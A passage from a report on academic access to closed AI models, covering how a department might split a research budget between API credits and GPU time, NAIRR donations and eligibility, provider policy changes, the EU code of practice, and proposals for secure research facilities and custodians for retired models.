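7. **Who paid for the queries, and what did the donor see or decide?** If the donor's model comes out best, check whether the authors gave the other models the same prompts, effort level and number of attempts.

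## What universities, funders and providers can add to credits

Universities and funders can pay to fill some of the gaps that credits leave, but only the provider can fill others. A department can rent processors for its interpretability researchers, but it can't buy log-probabilities that an API doesn't return or more time with a model that the provider has shut down.

### Dividing $50,000 among three projects

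Suppose a department has $50,000 for three projects: an evaluation of closed models, an interpretability study and a small training study. The costs below use the prices given earlier, including an illustrative $3 per hour for an H100.

The evaluation runs the 20,000-call study on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, at a total cost of $5,830 at batch prices. Each model also attempts each of 100 agent tasks five times, which adds $3,680 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. Adding 25% for failures and reviewers' requests brings the project's total to about $12,000.

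The interpretability group wants to repeat the Louvre experiment with 500 pairs of sentences, on a model with 70 billion weights and on two fine-tuned copies of it. This would take about 2,700 GPU-hours. Debugging and idle machines could easily add another 50%, so the group should budget for 4,000 hours, or $12,000.

The training group wants to compare two sets of training data, with three random seeds for each. The six models, each with three billion weights and trained on 60 billion tokens, need 4,500 GPU-hours in total. Adding a third for failed runs brings this to 6,000 GPU-hours, or $18,000.

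| | All credits | All processor time | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Fully funded | Open-weight models only | Fully funded, $12,000 |
| Interpretability | Can pay a closed model to grade answers, but can't pay for the experiment | Fully funded | Fully funded, $12,000 |
| Training | Can pay for labelling data, if the provider's terms allow it | Six models with 4.4 billion weights | Six models with three billion weights, $18,000 |
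| Left over | $38,000 | Nothing | $8,000 |

The split is clearly the best of the three options. If the evaluation group spent the whole $50,000, it could roughly halve its standard errors, but only by writing four times as many questions. Spending everything on processors would more than double the training group's money but make its models less than 50% larger, because training cost rises with the square of model size when the data grow in proportion. The department should keep the $8,000 as cash, since it won't know whether it needs queries or GPU-hours until the reviews arrive.

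It should also check what each group could get for free. OpenAI's research grants stop at $1,000, and Anthropic's $50,000 programme is for scientists who use Claude, so neither would cover much of this evaluation. The other two groups have better options, at least in the United States. The National Deep Inference Fabric gives free access to the internals of open models, and public supercomputers can run training jobs. A US department might therefore do best to spend its own cash on API charges, even though GPUs are scarce.

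### Public computing and donated credits in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers public computing and donated model access through one application process. The US National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF lists what companies pledged during the pilot, and NSF announced the Voltage Park gift separately. The largest gifts, and those that include closed models, were:

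| Donor | Pledge | Purpose or recipients |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and universities, and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to the Claude API | Ten researchers on climate projects |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | Computing and models, including OpenAI's |
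| Nvidia | $30 million in support | Mostly cloud computing |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 hours | Research projects in many fields |

At $3 an hour, Voltage Park's gift alone is worth more than twice OpenAI's two pledges combined. NAIRR is therefore a much bigger source of processor time than of access to closed models, although some of Microsoft's credits could pay for either.

Donations can also run out. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the available services in January 2026, but listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Microsoft has closed its call for one set of NAIRR partnerships. The publicly funded machines are probably more dependable. One of them, DeltaAI, has 456 H100s, which could in theory supply in 22 hours the 10,000 GPU-hours that the department's two GPU projects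 need.

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States and make their results openly available. Dahan and colleagues explain that applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of the GPU-hours, tokens or credits they need. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee matches successful projects to resources. Applicants hear within three months, wait another one to three weeks for access, and have 12 months to use the award. Those who don't yet know how much they need can request a start-up award, which takes no more than two weeks to review and lasts up to three months.

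The NAIRR pilot is becoming a permanent service. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a national portal and user support, so the processors and credits must still come from elsewhere. A separate $100 million programme, described in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026), will initially support ten regional hubs.

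Long-term funding is less certain. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reports that four senators reintroduced a bill in April 2026 to give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that both the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the cost of the hardware are rising faster than public investment.

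Australia's national merit scheme similarly awards time on two supercomputers, Gadi and Setonix. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports 245 applications in one round. Applicants asked for more than 2.2 billion hours of computing, nearly three times the scheme's annual share of the two machines. Because the scheme allocates computing time, Australian researchers who want to evaluate Claude or GPT-6 Sol have to find credits separately.

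### Who should choose the projects

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body, rather than the companies, decide who receives credits or deeper access. They also describe a weaker version, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2022, in which a review board would recommend projects but the developer could refuse them. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that NSF could run the stronger version in the United States, because it already distributes computing through NAIRR.

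NAIRR limits donors' influence somewhat, since its reviewers judge each proposal before the donors match it to a resource. But every donor has a representative on the matching committee, and donors can restrict how their gifts are used, as Anthropic did when it excluded evaluations of Claude. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the companies only if all the resources they request are government-funded, so that option doesn't help someone who wants to test a company's model.

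A public funder could avoid this problem by buying API access at the ordinary price. $1 million would pay for 83 evaluations like the department's, and the companies would have no say in which ones. Their usage policies would still apply, and some taxpayers might object to the money going to AI companies. Reviewing thousands of $1,000 requests would cost a lot relative to the awards, so the funder would do better to give each university a block of money to share out.

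### What providers could change

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" with more features than their commercial APIs. Harrington and Vermeulen made broader recommendations in 2024. The table below compares the main proposals with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered by late 2026.

| Change | What it would repair | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
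| Subsidised credits | Studies that researchers can't afford | Adopted: Google has added a programme and Anthropic offers much larger awards |
| Longer access to old snapshots | Reruns during and after peer review | Mixed: Anthropic preserves weights and keeps Claude Opus 3 available on request, but gives less notice of retirements |
| Log-probabilities | Expensive repeated sampling, and weak tests for changed models | Reversed for the strongest models |
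| Fine-tuning | Training experiments on closed models | Reversed at OpenAI, which is closing its service |
| Related models, including base models | Comparisons before and after a training stage | Companies sell several sizes, but base models have nearly disappeared |
| Fast appeals for researchers | Grant time lost to mistaken suspensions | OpenAI has an appeals route but gives researchers no deadline |
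| Independent selection | Company influence over research topics | Partly adopted through NAIRR |

Companies have mostly adopted the proposal that costs them little and brings in users, while access to the models themselves has become worse in several ways. This doesn't show that the companies ignored researchers, because they could have had other reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities are less useful with reasoning models, and keeping old models available takes up processors.

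Some of the remaining changes would be easy to make. Harrington and Vermeulen want companies to keep filters and moderation systems stable too, and to be open about them. A dated public list of changes would meet much of this request, and would let a researcher check whether a new filter explains a sudden rise in refusals. Bucknall and Trager want companies to explain how their fine-tuning services train a model. They think this information may not be very sensitive, because it need not reveal much about the original model. Researchers who could set only a multiplier on OpenAI's default learning rate would then know the default. Companies could also help studies of scale by publishing the relative sizes of their models, even if they kept the exact sizes secret.

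A research API would need careful labelling. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses, so they advise testing a released model's safety through its ordinary API.

Universities can collect real users' conversations without waiting for the companies to share data. Credits let researchers invent conversations, but they don't show what people really ask. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six companies they reviewed shared information about usage trends, and suggested a browser tool that would let users donate their prompts and the answers they received. A department could use donated conversations to check whether its 500 invented disputes resemble real ones, although people would probably leave out embarrassing or malicious exchanges.

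### What the EU code promises

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains rules on outside access, but their purpose is to help judge whether a model poses serious risks, which is narrower than supporting research. As Charnock and colleagues explain, companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Under the code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't specify what access each standard requires.

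Charnock and colleagues suggest that the level of access should depend on the release. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while a model with a large jump in capabilities would need grey-box access. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluators' results.

An academic group could serve as an outside evaluator and would then get much more than a credit holder does. But the commitment concerns risk evaluations, so it doesn't help a political scientist who needs labels or a linguist who wants activations. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a sum of credits or a copy of the weights, and a university can't use the code to demand access for a project on scientific merit alone.

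Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a right for researchers, letting them request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, a platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Two research organisations have used the law to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot chatbot. Harrington and Vermeulen think a similar legal duty may be necessary for AI models, because companies have been reluctant to give even the UK's AI Security Institute early access. But researchers can't use the present law, which covers platform data, to obtain API credits or model weights.

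### Theft, misuse and staff time

Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing activations. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to them could work out a close approximation of the model's weights without much difficulty. Keeping the weights on the company's servers is therefore not enough to protect them if the API returns every activation a user asks for.

A company could reduce this risk by returning less data. In the Louvre experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, the activations at ten tokens across all 80 layers come to about 6.6 million numbers, but the researcher needs only 800, one for each patched run, showing how far the patch moved the answer. The server could copy the activations internally and send back only those 800. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how well this would work. One thought outsiders could map where a model handles information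 without seeing the underlying values, while another expected the map to reveal a lot about the model's design, such as the number and size of its parts.

Misuse is a bigger concern for some kinds of access than for others. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Companies can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, record their activity and allow only the access each project needs. The study of disputed answers, for instance, needs log-probabilities and an old snapshot, but not a model without refusals. Bucknall and Trager also favour giving more access to people who have earned more trust, though they admit that someone would have to decide who qualifies and what counts as research.

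Bucknall and Trager propose sharing some details of a model only with researchers who promise to keep them confidential, which could prevent academics from publishing results that depend on those details. Before the work starts, a university should find out what the provider could ask researchers to remove from a paper.

Staff time is probably the hardest objection to answer. Someone has to check applicants, set up their accounts and investigate alerts. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and using shared standards to shorten negotiations. They argue that the benefits may outweigh the burden, partly because companies already take part in evaluations that no law requires. That is reasonable evidence about a few specialist evaluators whose results help a company release its model, but much weaker evidence about hundreds of academics whose results may not help it. It therefore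 makes sense for researchers to press hardest for changes that need no case-by-case review, such as clear version records and log-probabilities on models that can answer without reasoning.

### Secure facilities and a home for retired models

Some of the arrangements that would give researchers deeper access already exist, but not for closed models.

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
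| Remote experiments on the internals of open models | Running at the National Deep Inference Fabric |
| A secure computing environment for confidential government data | Available through NAIRR |
| A company keeping its own retired weights | Anthropic has promised this |
| A facility where academics study the internals of closed models | Proposed |
| A neutral custodian that runs retired closed models | An idea, with no known deposits |

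OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has proposed a way for a company to let researchers study its closed model without handing it over. As Harrington and Vermeulen describe it, the researcher writes her code using a mock model and mock data. The company then runs the code on the real model and lets her download the results. This would suit the Louvre experiment, whose steps she can specify in advance. It would be much slower for exploratory work, where each result determines the next experiment. If the company took one working day to check each submission, 50 rounds would take ten weeks.

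Working on the company's premises would be faster, and other industries already use supervised document rooms and staff escorts for outside inspectors. But a researcher with teaching duties can't easily spend a month in San Francisco, so on-site work suits a few important studies better than routine academic work. Cryptographic methods might eventually remove the need to travel, but Charnock and colleagues think the methods must first become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations.

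A custodian for retired models would have a simpler job, because most people who want to reproduce a study only need to send queries. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a trusted independent organisation could act as an intermediary between companies and researchers. The same organisation could hold old models. The company would deposit the weights and everything else needed to restore the original service, and researchers could compare new answers with saved ones to check that the restored model behaves as it did before.

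The custodian could open each model for one week every three months instead of running it continuously. If a model needs 32 GPUs at $1.10 per GPU-hour, as guessed earlier, each week would cost about $5,900, or about $24,000 a year, compared with $308,000 for continuous service. Ten models would cost about $240,000 a year, plus staff and security. A public funder could afford that, and a reviewer who wanted a rerun would usually wait less than three months.

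Security is the main argument against having a shared custodian hold retired models. A single break-in could expose several companies' models, and a model that is too old to sell may still reveal how its developer trains newer ones. A company could avoid this extra risk by offering access to its retired models from its own servers on the same quarterly timetable, which would be enough for most reproductions. But researchers would lose access if the company closed or changed its mind. A sensible compromise would be for companies to run the service themselves and agree in advance to transfer the weights to a custodian if they stop.
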